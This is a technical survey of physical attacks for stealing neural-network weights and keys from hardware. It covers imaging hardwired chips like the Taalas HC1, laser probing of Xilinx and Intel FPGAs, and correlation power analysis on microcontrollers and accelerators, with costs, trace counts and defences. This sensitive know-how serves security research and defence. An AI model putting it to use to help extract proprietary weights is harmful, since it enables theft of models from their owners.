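Trial and error works well for a program, because correct guesses produce valid instructions and readable text. An attacker can check guesses about weights against the typical distribution of trained weights. Most weights in a trained layer are close to zero and a few are large, so an attacker who mistook the lowest bit for the highest would see an implausible spread. Shuffling a layer does not change its distribution, so the order of the weights is harder to check this way. The attacker can check the order by running the reconstructed model, which will produce gibberish if whole layers are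 in the wrong order.

Because the HC1 holds a public model, Llama, it offers a shortcut to reading weights from Taalas chips. Anyone who obtained an HC1 could photograph part of it and compare the pattern with Llama's published weights, rounded in the same way, to learn which shapes stand for which values and how the model's layers are laid out on the die. If Taalas then built a private model on the same platform and changed only the two metal layers, much of that knowledge would carry over, so the HC1 would serve as a profiling device. So far, however, the public has mostly used the HC1 through a chatbot and a paid online service, which don't give users physical access to a card.

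A designer who wanted updatable weights might use flash memory instead of ROM. Flash stores bits as charge instead of visible shapes, but in 2016 Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods read its contents with an electron microscope.

### The scale of eight billion weights

The HC1 is far larger than Lanieri's chip. If one transistor stores one weight, the HC1 has 8 billion cells to classify. If each bit needs its own transistor, 3-bit weights would take 24 billion cells and 6-bit weights 48 billion, both within the chip's 53 billion transistors.

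Taalas has not published how much of the die the ROM occupies. Even if the ROM filled all 815 square millimetres, each weight would have only about 0.1 square micrometres, a square about 320 nanometres on a side.

The time needed for imaging depends on the level of detail. Suppose that each pixel covers 5 nanometres, enough to put several pixels across the finest wires, and that the microscope records 10 million pixels a second. Both figures are assumptions. One layer then requires

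815 mm² ÷ (5 nm)² ≈ 33 trillion pixels,

or about 33 terabytes at one byte per pixel. Recording them would take 38 days of continuous work, and two layers would take 75. If each image covered a square 50 micrometres wide, software would have to join about 326,000 images for each layer. The two layers may, however, be higher up in the chip, where wires are wider. With 10-nanometre pixels the total falls to about 19 days.

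Polishing may be harder than imaging. The die is about 28 millimetres square, and the attacker has to expose a layer perhaps tens of nanometres thick across all of it. A damaged patch of one square millimetre would contain about 10 million weights. But every HC1 carries the same weights, so an attacker with several chips could fill gaps in the photographs of one with photographs of another.

Software will also misread some cells that are in good condition. If there are *N* weights, each stored in *k* cells, and the software misreads any one cell with a small probability *p*, the number of wrong weights is roughly

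*N* × *k* × *p*.

The error rates in this table are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. They are not measurements from the HC1 or any other chip.

| Assumed error rate per cell | Wrong weights, one cell per weight | Wrong weights, six cells per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 48,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 4,800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 48,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 8 | 48 |

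A neural network can tolerate more reading errors than a cryptographic key, for which a single wrong bit that the attacker cannot locate is a serious problem. Taalas's rounding already shifts nearly all of the 8 billion weights slightly, and the model still works, so a few thousand scattered errors would probably do little harm. However, rounding moves a weight by only a small step, while misreading its highest bit can move it across half of its range. Eight million such errors could well spoil the model.

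The attacker can reduce the number of wrong weights by photographing three chips and taking a majority vote on each cell. If the error rate is 1 in 10,000 and errors are independent, two of the three readings will be wrong about 3 times in 100 million, which cuts 800,000 wrong weights to about 240. Voting does not help where the software misreads a certain shape every time, but the comparison with Llama's public weights should expose the pattern in those errors. Briefly training the recovered model on ordinary text could also repair some of the remaining damage, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it from scratch.

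### The $50,000 estimate

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025), published three months before the HC1 came out, estimates the cost of this kind of attack. It proposes a chip with hardwired weights for laptops and other consumer devices, made on an older 28-nanometre process, and presents security as one of the chip's benefits. Someone who controls an ordinary GPU can copy a model from it in under an hour with free software. To copy one from the proposed chip, an attacker would need a focused ion beam, an electron microscope and image-processing workstations. Li estimates that this equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent, and that the work would take specialists three to six months. The paper concludes that hardwiring raises the cost of theft to at least $50,000.

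This argument relies on evidence from other chips, since Li had no hardwired chip to attack. The evidence for the design consists of calculations and small tests on a programmable chip, and the one complete network that Li hardwired was three times too big to fit on that chip. Li cites a 2011 conference paper by Torrance and James, on the state of the art at that time, for the cost of reverse engineering.

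The $50,000 floor is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. At Li's rates, it pays for five to ten days of rental. Renting the laboratory for the full three to six months would cost $450,000 to $1.8 million, about as much as buying the equipment. The floor makes sense only if the attacker needs the machines for about a week and does the rest of the work at a desk. On the assumptions above, the HC1 would need 19 to 75 days of microscope time, costing $95,000 to $750,000 at the same rates, before any polishing or analysis.

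Li's cost floor may also be too high because an attacker might recover the weights for less money from millions of recordings of the chip's power use. Li acknowledges this possibility but says the usual methods can't be applied to billions of values without new techniques. The $50,000 oscilloscope and $20,000 of probes that the paper lists for this attack cost more than the floor, so any saving would have to come from cheaper or rented instruments. The countermeasures Li suggests would add 10 to 20 per cent to the chip's area and power use.

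How much these sums deter attackers depends on what the model cost to train. Li considers them a practical deterrent for specialised models that cost $500,000 to $5 million, and recommends further safeguards for those that cost $50 million or more. That recommendation seems right for a model that fits on one chip, since a rival could pay for the whole laboratory with a small fraction of the training cost.

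A frontier model would not fit on one chip. Taalas plans for its second generation to hold about 20 billion weights per chip, so a model the size of DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, would need about 34 chips, each with different contents. If each chip took 75 days to image, imaging them all on one microscope would take 2,550 days, or about seven years. At Li's rates, this would cost $13 million to $26 million. That is a large sum for a criminal group but not for a government, and The Next Platform puts the cost of training such models in the billions of dollars.

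### A theft that the owner cannot undo

An attacker needs to succeed only once, because anyone who has the recovered weights can run them on ordinary GPUs. That is true of any stolen model, but the owner of a hardwired one also has fewer ways to prevent another theft. When researchers find a vulnerability in a server, the operator can change the software, replace the keys and re-encrypt the weights, but the contents of a mask ROM are fixed for the life of the chip. The owner can order chips with a newer model, but the weights on every card already sold or installed remain readable.

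Most of the defences that protect keys on other chips don't suit this one. Attestation and a list of approved devices can prevent weights from being sent to a missing card, but a hardwired card already contains them. Encrypting the ROM would require decrypting each weight before use, which would remove much of the speed and density that justify the design. Taalas could scramble the positions of the weights on the die, but if it used the same arrangement on a chip for a public model, attackers could work out the arrangement from that chip.

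A more promising defence is to keep part of the model out of the ROM. Li suggests a hybrid chip in which 60 to 70 per cent of the weights are hardwired and the rest are in static RAM. Li's aim is to allow updates, but the split would also leave someone who photographed the chip with an incomplete model. The level of protection is uncertain, because an attacker might be able to retrain the missing part for much less than it would cost to train the whole model.

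The HC1 already allows a simpler version of the same idea. A company could hardwire a public model and put its private work in an adapter, which the chip holds in static RAM and loses soon after the power goes off. Photographs of the die would then reveal only the public model. The adapter would still need the same protection as any other weights while it is being sent to the chip.

A company that hardwires an entire private model into chips has to rely on guarding the design files and the cards. It must share the weights before the first chip exists, because the chip designer and the factory need them to make the two metal layers. A thief who stole those design files would not need to polish and photograph a chip. Once the cards are made, the owner has to account for each one until it is destroyed, including cards that fail, because a chip that no longer runs can still contain every weight.

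## Reading keys with a laser through the back of a chip: Xilinx FPGAs

Unlike the HC1, whose model is fixed in its wiring, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has a circuit that is configured after manufacture. It contains a large grid of small logic cells and switchable wires, and a file called the bitstream configures them. Most FPGAs keep these settings in static RAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so they reload the file from a separate flash chip each time they start.

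FPGAs suit neural networks because an engineer can tailor the circuit to a particular network. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) note in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* that ready-made tools and pre-trained models have made such accelerators easy to deploy. An accelerator's bitstream contains its design. If the designer also stores the weights in the FPGA's own memory, the bitstream can include them as that memory's initial contents, in which case it contains the whole model.

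Manufacturers can encrypt the bitstream to protect it in the flash chip, as they can with the RP2350's program. The FPGA decrypts it with a key stored in fuses or a small battery-backed memory, where software cannot read it. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers centred on the Technical University of Berlin published three laser attacks on FPGAs. Two defeated bitstream encryption on chips from Xilinx, now part of AMD, and the third broke a cipher running on an Intel chip.

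### Seeing through silicon

Silicon blocks visible light but lets infrared through at wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres. Metal wiring hides the transistors from the front of a die, but a flip chip's back faces up, leaving only silicon between the microscope and the transistors. On one Xilinx chip this silicon was 750 micrometres thick, and the researchers photographed the circuit through it without removing anything.

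Chip companies use infrared microscopes in this way to find faults in their own products. All three attacks used a Hamamatsu PHEMOS-1000 microscope, which laboratories rent out with an operator for about $300 an hour. Unlike a microprobe, the laser does not touch the chip's wires.

### Reading the file as the chip decrypts it

The amount of laser light that a transistor reflects changes slightly with the voltage on it. In optical probing, an attacker measures these changes. The attacker can scan the beam across the chip and keep only reflections that vary at a chosen frequency, which gives a map of the transistors that switch at that frequency. The attacker can also hold the beam on one spot to record the signal there over time, but has to repeat the recording many times and average out the noise.

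Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, used both on a Xilinx Kintex-7, a 28-nanometre chip. Slides by Rahman and Asadi (2021), in *Applications of optical analysis in Reverse-Engineering*, and by Pretterhofer (2021), in *Bitstream Encryption Vulnerabilities*, explain the steps. Tajik's team first mapped clock activity while the chip loaded an encrypted file and then an unencrypted one. The decryption circuit was active only in the first case, which showed where it was. Next they loaded files whose decrypted contents repeated a simple pattern such as 101010, so that the wires carrying decrypted data switched at a known frequency and stood out on the map. Finally they held the beam on each of these places in turn and read the data.

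The attack recovered the decrypted design data but not the key. It would work much the same way with a different cipher, since the attacker reads the decrypted output. According to Pretterhofer, recording the raw data took 43 minutes. Tajik and colleagues report less than 10 working days for the whole job, including the search for the right circuits.

Three years later, *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) described an attack on this family of chips that needs no laser. It exploits a flaw in how the chips handle encrypted files. An attacker can alter an encrypted file so that the FPGA writes part of the decrypted contents to a register that survives a reset, then read the register. Pretterhofer says decrypting a whole file takes three to four hours. An expensive physical attack may therefore matter less than a flaw in the same product that is cheap to exploit.

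### Reading the key with the power off

Xilinx's next generation, UltraScale, has defences against repeated measurement. The chip can count how often it restarts and erase the key after too many attempts, and it can change keys several times while loading one file. But these defences work only when the chip has power. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues switched off a 20-nanometre Kintex UltraScale and attacked the battery-backed memory that still held the key.

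Each cell in that memory is a pair of inverters, with two transistors switched on and two switched off. A laser spot heats one transistor at a time, producing a small voltage at the junction between the metal contact and the silicon. If the transistor is on, this voltage reaches the other inverter and makes one of its switched-off transistors leak, which slightly raises the current from the battery. If the transistor is off, the voltage has no effect. A scan that records the battery current at every point therefore shows which transistors are on. In the images, a 0 appeared as a line along one diagonal of the cell and a 1 as a line along the other.

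The researchers learned where each key bit was by loading known keys into a chip they controlled. They tested an automatic reader on five random keys, a key of all zeros and a key of all ones, and it read every bit correctly. Finding and mapping the memory took about 7 hours, and reading each further key took less than 15 minutes. The target chip needed no preparation and survived, whereas IOActive's ion beam attack on the RP2350 destroyed the chip.

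Later work made the attack more accessible. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) tried a cheaper setup on the same type of chip. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) trained neural networks to read keys from laser images without knowing the layout of the memory. An attacker can also use a stolen key for sabotage. In one experiment, described in an abstract on Semiconductor Engineering, researchers used keys read with failure-analysis equipment to tamper with an FPGA's encrypted bitstream.

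### Photographing a halted chip

Ordinary optical probing detects only transistors that switch. In laser logic state imaging, the attacker stops the chip's clock and adds a small ripple to the supply voltage. The ripple affects the light reflected only from transistors that are on, so a scan shows the bits the chip held when it stopped.

In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020), Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues used this technique against masking, a standard defence against power measurement. Their target was an Intel Cyclone IV, a 60-nanometre FPGA, running the AES cipher. The chip was not a bare flip chip, so they had to open the package, thin the silicon to 25 micrometres and mount the chip upside down on their own board.

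Masking splits each secret bit into several random shares, which give the bit when combined by exclusive-or. In one test, the three shares of the first key byte were A6, 28 and 39 in hexadecimal, and

A6 ⊕ 28 ⊕ 39 = B7,

the first byte of the key. Someone who knows only two of the shares learns nothing about the byte. The defence assumes that an attacker can watch only a few wires at a time, which is reasonable for needles. It fails against an image that contains every share. The team read all 384 bits of a three-share key, and all 640 bits of a five-share key, without an error.

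They also attacked a two-share version without using the positions of the key registers. They took 12 images at successive clock cycles and gave the bits to a program that solves logical constraints. The program worked out which register held what, and from that found the key, in 1 hour and 47 minutes.

The table compares the three attacks. The costs assume $300 an hour, and the figure for optical probing also assumes eight-hour days at the microscope.

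| Method | Target and process | Recovered | Time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical probing | Xilinx Kintex-7, 28 nm | Decrypted bitstream data | Under 10 working days | Up to $24,000 |
| Thermal laser stimulation | Xilinx Kintex UltraScale, 20 nm | 256-bit bitstream key | 7 hours to develop, then under 15 minutes per key | $2,100, then $75 per key |
| Logic state imaging, known layout | Intel Cyclone IV, 60 nm | 128-bit AES key | 65 minutes (3 shares) or 108 minutes (5 shares) | $325 or $540 |
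| Logic state imaging, unknown layout | Intel Cyclone IV, 60 nm | 128-bit AES key | 24 hours of imaging (2 shares) | $7,200 |

These rates are good for keys and poor for weights. The Intel attack needed 2.7 minutes for every 16 bits. A small network with a million 8-bit weights has 8 million bits, which would take

8,000,000 ÷ 16 × 2.7 minutes = 1,350,000 minutes,

or about 2.6 years and $6.75 million in rent. Krachenfels and colleagues think a more stable microscope could cut the time by up to 60 per cent, which still leaves about a year.

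### What encryption did not hide in a commercial accelerator

AMD sells the deep-learning processing unit (DPU), a neural-network accelerator for Xilinx chips. Customers receive it as an encrypted design that they can use but not read, so they can't see how it divides up a layer or the order in which it processes the numbers. An attacker who wants to measure the weights as they pass through the circuit needs this information to know which number the chip is processing at any moment.

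Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration*, reverse-engineered an encrypted neural network accelerator without decrypting the design or using a laser. According to *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), they measured the chip's electromagnetic radiation and worked out how data flows through the accelerator and when it performs each step. A summary of their conference talk reports that they also recovered the model's weights in full.

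The encrypted design stayed secret, but that did not protect the weights. Someone has to work out the schedule only once for each accelerator design, and others can then build on the result. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* assumes the schedule is already known and focuses on extracting data.

### Smaller transistors and blocked views

The smallest detail that a microscope can separate is about

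*R* = 0.61 × *λ* / *NA*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For the 1.3-micrometre laser and the strongest ordinary lens in these experiments, with an aperture of 0.71, *R* is about 1.1 micrometres. A solid immersion lens, which sits directly on the silicon, raises the aperture to about 3. With a 1,064-nanometre laser, that gives roughly 220 nanometres. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that this is too coarse for irregular logic on the newest processes, especially if designers pack the gates that handle a key close together.

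Rahman and Asadi answer that the distance between places carrying different data matters more than the size of a transistor, and can be much larger. The UltraScale key memory supports their argument. Its cells measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, nearly 100 times the area of an ordinary memory cell on a 20-nanometre process. Lohrke and colleagues suspect that the designers chose large cells for reliability and long battery life. They expect thermal stimulation to read cells down to about 2 micrometres with their ordinary lens and about 470 nanometres with a recent immersion lens.

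An ordinary memory cell at 20 nanometres is only about 300 nanometres wide, which is below that limit. Weights in dense on-chip memory could therefore be safe from this method even when the key on the same chip is not. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) reports a similar result from simple infrared photography of a 22-nanometre chip, which showed the memory blocks but not the individual cells.

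A 650-nanometre visible laser would show finer detail, roughly halving the resolution limit if the aperture stayed the same. But the silicon has to be thinned to about 10 micrometres before visible light gets through, according to the University of Florida's *Lecture 18 Optical Inspection Principle* (2021), and in 2021 many instruments did not offer such lasers. Thinning a large die that much also risks breaking it.

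The attacker also has to repeat the computation or stop it. Repeating it is easy when the target is a model's weights, unless the chip limits restarts. Stopping it is easy if the clock signal comes from outside the chip. If the chip generates its own clock, Krachenfels and colleagues suggest cutting the clock line with a focused ion beam or, in some FPGAs, disabling the clock with a laser-induced fault. Lowering the supply voltage is less destructive. In 2013, researchers did this to a smartcard from Infineon's SLE 66 family, the family Tarnovsky attacked, and its clock stopped while its memory kept the data. *Chypnosis* (2025) develops undervolting into a method for attacking data held still on a chip.

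Halting a data-centre accelerator would also reduce the heat that has to leave through its exposed back, but the attacker would need a way to stop a chip with many internal clocks.

When dies are stacked vertically, only the top one is visible, and removing it cuts the connections to those below. Dies mounted side by side, as a GPU and its HBM stacks are, can all have their backs facing up. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also put the power wiring on the back of the die, where the metal blocks infrared light. This wiring is probably the strongest obstacle to all three methods, but it also blocks the view chipmakers use to find faults, so they have their own reason to develop a replacement.

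### Defences against the laser

Silicon light sensors, which were among the defences on Tarnovsky's chip, do not detect the laser because its infrared photons have too little energy to free electrons in silicon. Temperature sensors might detect the heating, but they need power and would have to run independently of the main clock. An attacker can polish off an opaque coating, and although an active coating can detect its own removal, it can do so only while the chip is on.

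Lohrke and colleagues propose countering thermal stimulation by hiding the signal in electrical noise on the battery line. They tested a circuit that drew an average of 1.3 microamperes. When its current varied by 300 nanoamperes, some key bits were still readable after averaging and filtering. At 400 nanoamperes, even the outline of the memory disappeared. The battery would last an estimated 11 years with the chip permanently unplugged, not counting the power used by the noise source.

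Logic state imaging depends on a ripple in the supply voltage, so an on-chip regulator that keeps the voltage steady could block it. *CONCEALING-Gate* (Rahman, Dipu and colleagues, 2021) instead exploits the attacker's limited resolution, placing extra gates so close to the sensitive ones that their signals merge under the laser. Krachenfels and colleagues suggested moving secret bits between registers at random. Because an FPGA's circuit can be changed, the circuit itself can also be moved. One later design, tested at 28 nanometres, detects the laser and moves the sensitive circuit elsewhere without stopping the chip.

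Most of these defences require a new chip. The owner of an existing UltraScale device can load its key in encrypted form, so that a laser reveals only the encrypted version. That stops a thief from reading the design, but not from copying the encrypted key and bitstream to another UltraScale chip and running them there. To prevent this, the owner can make the design check the chip's serial number, but must then prepare a separate bitstream for every device. Both measures depend on a second key, which is built into the chip's metal, decrypts the first key, and is the same in every UltraScale device.

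## Recovering weights from power measurements: microcontrollers and small accelerators

The laser attacks on FPGAs read keys well but were too slow for weights. A power measurement is much cruder because it adds up the activity of the whole chip, but it is quick to repeat, and one recording covers every weight the chip uses during that run. Researchers separated the weights in this mixed signal with a statistical method borrowed from attacks on encryption.

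### From keys to weights

In 1999 Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published *Differential Power Analysis*, which showed that the current a smartcard draws can reveal its key. Sometimes a single trace, a recording of that current over time, is enough. A plain implementation of the RSA cipher squares a number for every bit of the key but multiplies only when the bit is 1, and the two operations look different on an oscilloscope. Reading a trace by eye this way is called simple power analysis.

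Differential power analysis works even when the power traces show no visible pattern. The attacker records traces of many encryptions of known data, guesses a small part of the key, and uses the guess to predict one bit inside the chip for each encryption. The attacker then sorts the traces into two groups by the predicted bit. The groups' averages differ slightly if the guess is right, but match if it is wrong, because the sorting is then more or less random. In 2004 Eric Brier, Christophe Clavier and Francis Olivier developed this into correlation analysis, in which the attacker predicts how many bits are set or change rather than the value of a single bit.

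These methods are powerful because the attacker can guess a key piece by piece. A 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, but an attacker who tests each of its 16 bytes separately needs only 256 guesses per byte.

The same approach suits a neural network, which spends most of its time multiplying an input *x* by a weight *w* and adding the product to a running total. If the attacker knows *x*, *w* is the secret to recover, in place of the key byte.

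### A worked example

The usual leakage model for a microcontroller is the Hamming weight (HW), the number of bits set to 1 in a value. Chips draw current mainly when bits change, and *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) explains that a microcontroller resets the wires of its data bus to 0 before each instruction. The Hamming weight of the next value on the bus therefore equals the number of bits that change.

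Suppose the secret weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker feeds in the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 7. The attacker multiplies each candidate weight by each input and counts the set bits in the product. The last column gives the measured signal, in arbitrary units.

| Input *x* | 3*x* in binary | HW(3*x*) | 5*x* in binary | HW(5*x*) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 101 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 110 | 2 | 1010 | 2 | 1.9 |
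| 3 | 1001 | 2 | 1111 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 10101 | 3 | 100011 | 3 | 3.0 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely a prediction *h* rises and falls with the measurement *t*. With *h̄* and *t̄* as their averages, it is

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*t* − *t̄*) / √(Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²).

The measurements average 2.8, so they differ from their average by −0.7, −0.9, 1.4 and 0.2. The predictions for a weight of 5 average 2.75 and differ from it by −0.75, −0.75, 1.25 and 0.25. Multiplying these pairs and adding the results gives 3.0, so

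*r* = 3.0 / √(2.75 × 3.30) ≈ 0.996.

For a weight of 3, the same calculation gives 0.2 / √(0.75 × 3.30) ≈ 0.13. The attacker concludes that the weight is 5.

The units do not matter, because a constant offset or scale does not change the correlation coefficient. The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly when the multiplication takes place, because they can calculate the correlation at each of the thousands of samples in a trace and look for a peak. Real signals are much noisier than this example, so the correct guess may reach a correlation of only 0.06, which takes thousands of traces to distinguish from chance.

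### Weights that look alike

Some weights have exactly the same predicted signal. Doubling a binary number adds a 0 to the end and leaves the number of 1s unchanged, so 5*x* and 10*x* always have the same Hamming weight when *x* is positive. For the inputs above, the predicted values are 2, 2, 4 and 3 for both weight 5 and weight 10, so collecting more traces will not distinguish them.

The other common leakage model is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change between two values, HD(*a*, *b*) = HW(*a* ⊕ *b*). It fits FPGAs and other custom circuits, whose registers keep their old value until the new one arrives. But it doesn't separate a weight of 5 from a weight of 10 if the register goes from one product of the weight to another. With inputs 1 and 3, a weight of 5 takes the register from 0101 to 1111 and a weight of 10 takes it from 01010 to 11110, so two bits change in both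 cases. The model helps only if the register previously held a value that does not scale with the weight. For example, if the register held 1, a change to 5 flips one bit, while a change to 10 flips three.

Later additions usually resolve this ambiguity. Suppose the first weight is either 5 or 10, the next is 3, and both inputs are 1. The running total is either 8 (1000 in binary, with one bit set) or 13 (1101, with three). An attacker who does not yet know the second weight has to test pairs, and (10, 6) gives the same bit counts as (5, 3). However, 8-bit weights range from −128 to 127, so the whole set cannot be doubled if any weight is above 63. It also cannot be halved if any weight is odd.

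Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, encountered this problem on an FPGA holding the weights 120, 73 and −96. Even with 100,000 traces, the correct value of the first weight ranked only about 50th among the 256 candidates. They kept the best 50, found the best second and third weights for each, and chose the combination with the highest final correlation, which was correct. The weight 73 is odd and above 63, so it determines the scale of the other two.

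### Copying a network from a microcontroller

Batina's team applied these methods to whole networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, a type common in wearables and other small devices. They measured electromagnetic radiation with a small probe close to the chip instead of the supply current. The analysis is the same, although for radiation it is often called CEMA instead of CPA.

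Timing revealed the activation function, the non-linear step that a neuron applies to its total. ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with 0, took about 6 microseconds, and softmax took about 814. Sigmoid and tanh had similar averages, 189 and 185 microseconds, but tanh sometimes finished in 52, while sigmoid always took at least 152.

Multiplications and activation functions look different in a trace, so the team could count the neurons by eye in small networks with up to three hidden layers. The boundaries between layers were much harder to see. To find them, the team tested each neuron's multiplications against two sets of numbers, the inputs to the current layer and the outputs of the neurons already recovered. The set with the higher correlation showed which layer the neuron belonged to.

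Correlation analysis then recovered the weights. On the 8-bit chip, these were 32-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the power of two) and 23 for the mantissa (the digits). The chip handles these numbers one byte at a time, so the team could attack each byte separately. To limit the guesses, the team assumed that the weights lay between −5 and 5 and tested values in steps of 0.01. About 1,000 traces were enough for each test, and the Cortex-M3 needed roughly twice as many.

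In one case, a wrong guess scored higher than the correct one, and the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. An error this small has little effect on a neural network, whereas an attack on a cryptographic key fails if any bit is wrong.

The attack recovers weights one layer at a time. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights and activation function, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer. The same traces can be used to recover many weights, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the network.

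The team copied three larger networks on the Cortex-M3.

| Network | Task | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers with 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Analysing power traces from an encryption device | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers with 200 neurons each | Recognising handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Convolutional network with seven layers | Classifying small colour photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

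The digit network has about 279,000 weights, and their average error after recovery approached 0.0025. The convolutional network used 8-bit weights and needed more measurements. The correct weight stood out after about 50,000 traces, or 10,000 if the attacker targeted the moment the chip shortened the product to 8 bits.

*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, also describes the reverse attack, in which someone who already knows the network's weights recovers a user's input. A single measurement is enough because the chip multiplies each input value by many known weights during one run, so an input is not safe even if a microcontroller processes it only once.

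The copies were nearly perfect, but the conditions were favourable. Batina and colleagues ran their own software, without countermeasures, and used signals from the board that marked the start and end of each computation. They also opened the chips' packages to improve the signal, which makes the experiment semi-invasive. They argue that better antennas would make this unnecessary, but they did not test it. Work by Saurav Maji and colleagues, who recovered networks from several microcontrollers using only power and timing, partly supports this argument. However, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay say in *AI Attacks AI* that Maji's team had switched off components that a commercial device would use.

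### Many multiplications at once

A microcontroller performs one multiplication at a time, so each appears at its own point in the power trace, while an accelerator performs many at once and the trace shows their combined power use. Researchers have studied this effect on FPGAs, where they can choose the accelerator's size.

Many accelerators use a systolic array, a grid of units that each multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. Kota Yoshida and colleagues attacked one with nine units. They analysed the units one after another, using each result in the next step, and needed 100,000 traces to recover nine integer weights, according to the survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021). They assumed the attacker knew the accelerator and the network's architecture.

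Li and colleagues found that the shape of the array affects how easily its weights can be recovered. They recovered the weights of a single column of three units from 20,000 traces. With three such columns side by side, they recovered only three of the nine weights from 460,000 traces. The same input travels across all the columns, so one unit's power use is partly correlated with another's, which distorts the analysis. The last column's weights were the easiest to recover because no other column came after it.

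The team solved the problem by using an identical board as a profiling device. They loaded the last column's weights into it, set all the others to zero, and recorded its power use for the same inputs. Subtracting these recordings from the target's traces removed the last column's contribution and exposed the next column's. Repeating this recovered all nine weights with 40,000 traces from the target.

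In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) attacked a binarized network, in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their accelerator recognised handwritten digits and ran on a Xilinx Kintex-7, the type of FPGA that Tajik's team read with a laser. It added or subtracted the pixels of an image in a tree of adders, first in pairs, then in fours, and so on. A register at the second level depends on four pixels and four weights, so an attacker has only 16 combinations of weights to test. The correct combination stood out after about 45,000 power traces in one experiment. Another experiment needed only 200 traces, on a protected version of the circuit with its protection switched off.

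### How far parallelism protects the weights

In January 2026, Brosch, Probst and colleagues measured how the attack weakens as the number of multiplication units grows (*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*). In their design, every unit receives the same input at the same time and multiplies it by a different weight.

This arrangement is harder to attack than parallel encryption hardware. Units that encrypt different data produce independent noise, which averages out over more traces. Units that share an input produce signals that rise and fall together, and averaging does not remove them. In simulations, the correlation of the correct guess for the eighth weight in a unit followed the curve

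*ρ*(*n*) = 0.482 × e^(−0.507*n*) + 0.393,

where *n* is the number of units. It gives 0.46 for 4 units, 0.40 for 8 and 0.39 for 15. The correlation never falls to zero, but wrong guesses match the combined signal just as well. In the simulations they overtook the correct guess at about 15 units, even without noise.

On a real FPGA, the attack failed with 100,000 traces when the design had 8 or more units. With a single unit, it needed about 20,000 traces. The team had to guess two weights together, testing 65,536 pairs, because loading the next input masked the signal of the first weight alone. Even with a single unit, the correct pair's correlation was 0.79, only slightly higher than the 0.77 of the best wrong pair.

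Brosch and colleagues say that their limit applies only where units share an input. It therefore doesn't conflict with the attack on the binarized network, whose adder tree handles hundreds of pixels at once. Each part of the tree works on different pixels, so the rest of the tree adds independent noise that more traces can average out.

Brosch and colleagues also describe a more limited result for Gongye's attack on an encrypted accelerator than the conference summary, which reported full recovery of the weights. They say Gongye's team extracted weights only from filters in the first two layers that had one input and one output channel, with all inputs but one set to zero. Evidence from other commercial accelerators is weaker still. Gupta and colleagues describe an attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick that recovered only part of the weights and relied on strong assumptions.

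| Attack | Target | Weights recovered | Traces from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Cortex-M3, 8-bit weights | All | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Yoshida and colleagues | FPGA, nine units | 9 | 100,000 |
| Li and colleagues | FPGA, one column of three units | 3 | 20,000 |
| Li and colleagues | FPGA, three columns, no profiling device | 3 of 9 | 460,000 |
| Li and colleagues | FPGA, three columns, with a profiling device | 9 of 9 | 40,000 |
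| Dubey and colleagues | FPGA, binarized weights | 4 in each test | 200 to 45,000 |
| Brosch and colleagues | FPGA, one unit | 2 | 20,000 |
| Brosch and colleagues | FPGA, eight or more units | None | Failed at 100,000 |

### What the attacker needs first

All these attacks require known inputs, which someone who owns a device can often supply, for example through its normal interface. The attacker does not necessarily need the outputs. Dubey and colleagues point out that their attack works without the network's answers or confidence scores. A company can make a model harder to copy through queries by returning less information, but that does not stop an attack that measures power.

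The attacker also has to repeat the computation thousands of times with the weights unchanged. Batina's team collected 200 extra traces in under a minute, but when they recorded each input ten times and averaged the results, each averaged trace took just over a second. At that rate, 50,000 traces would take about 14 hours. The traces also need a lot of storage. One run of the smallest network in the team's accuracy tests, which had about 6,000 weights, produced 4.6 million samples.

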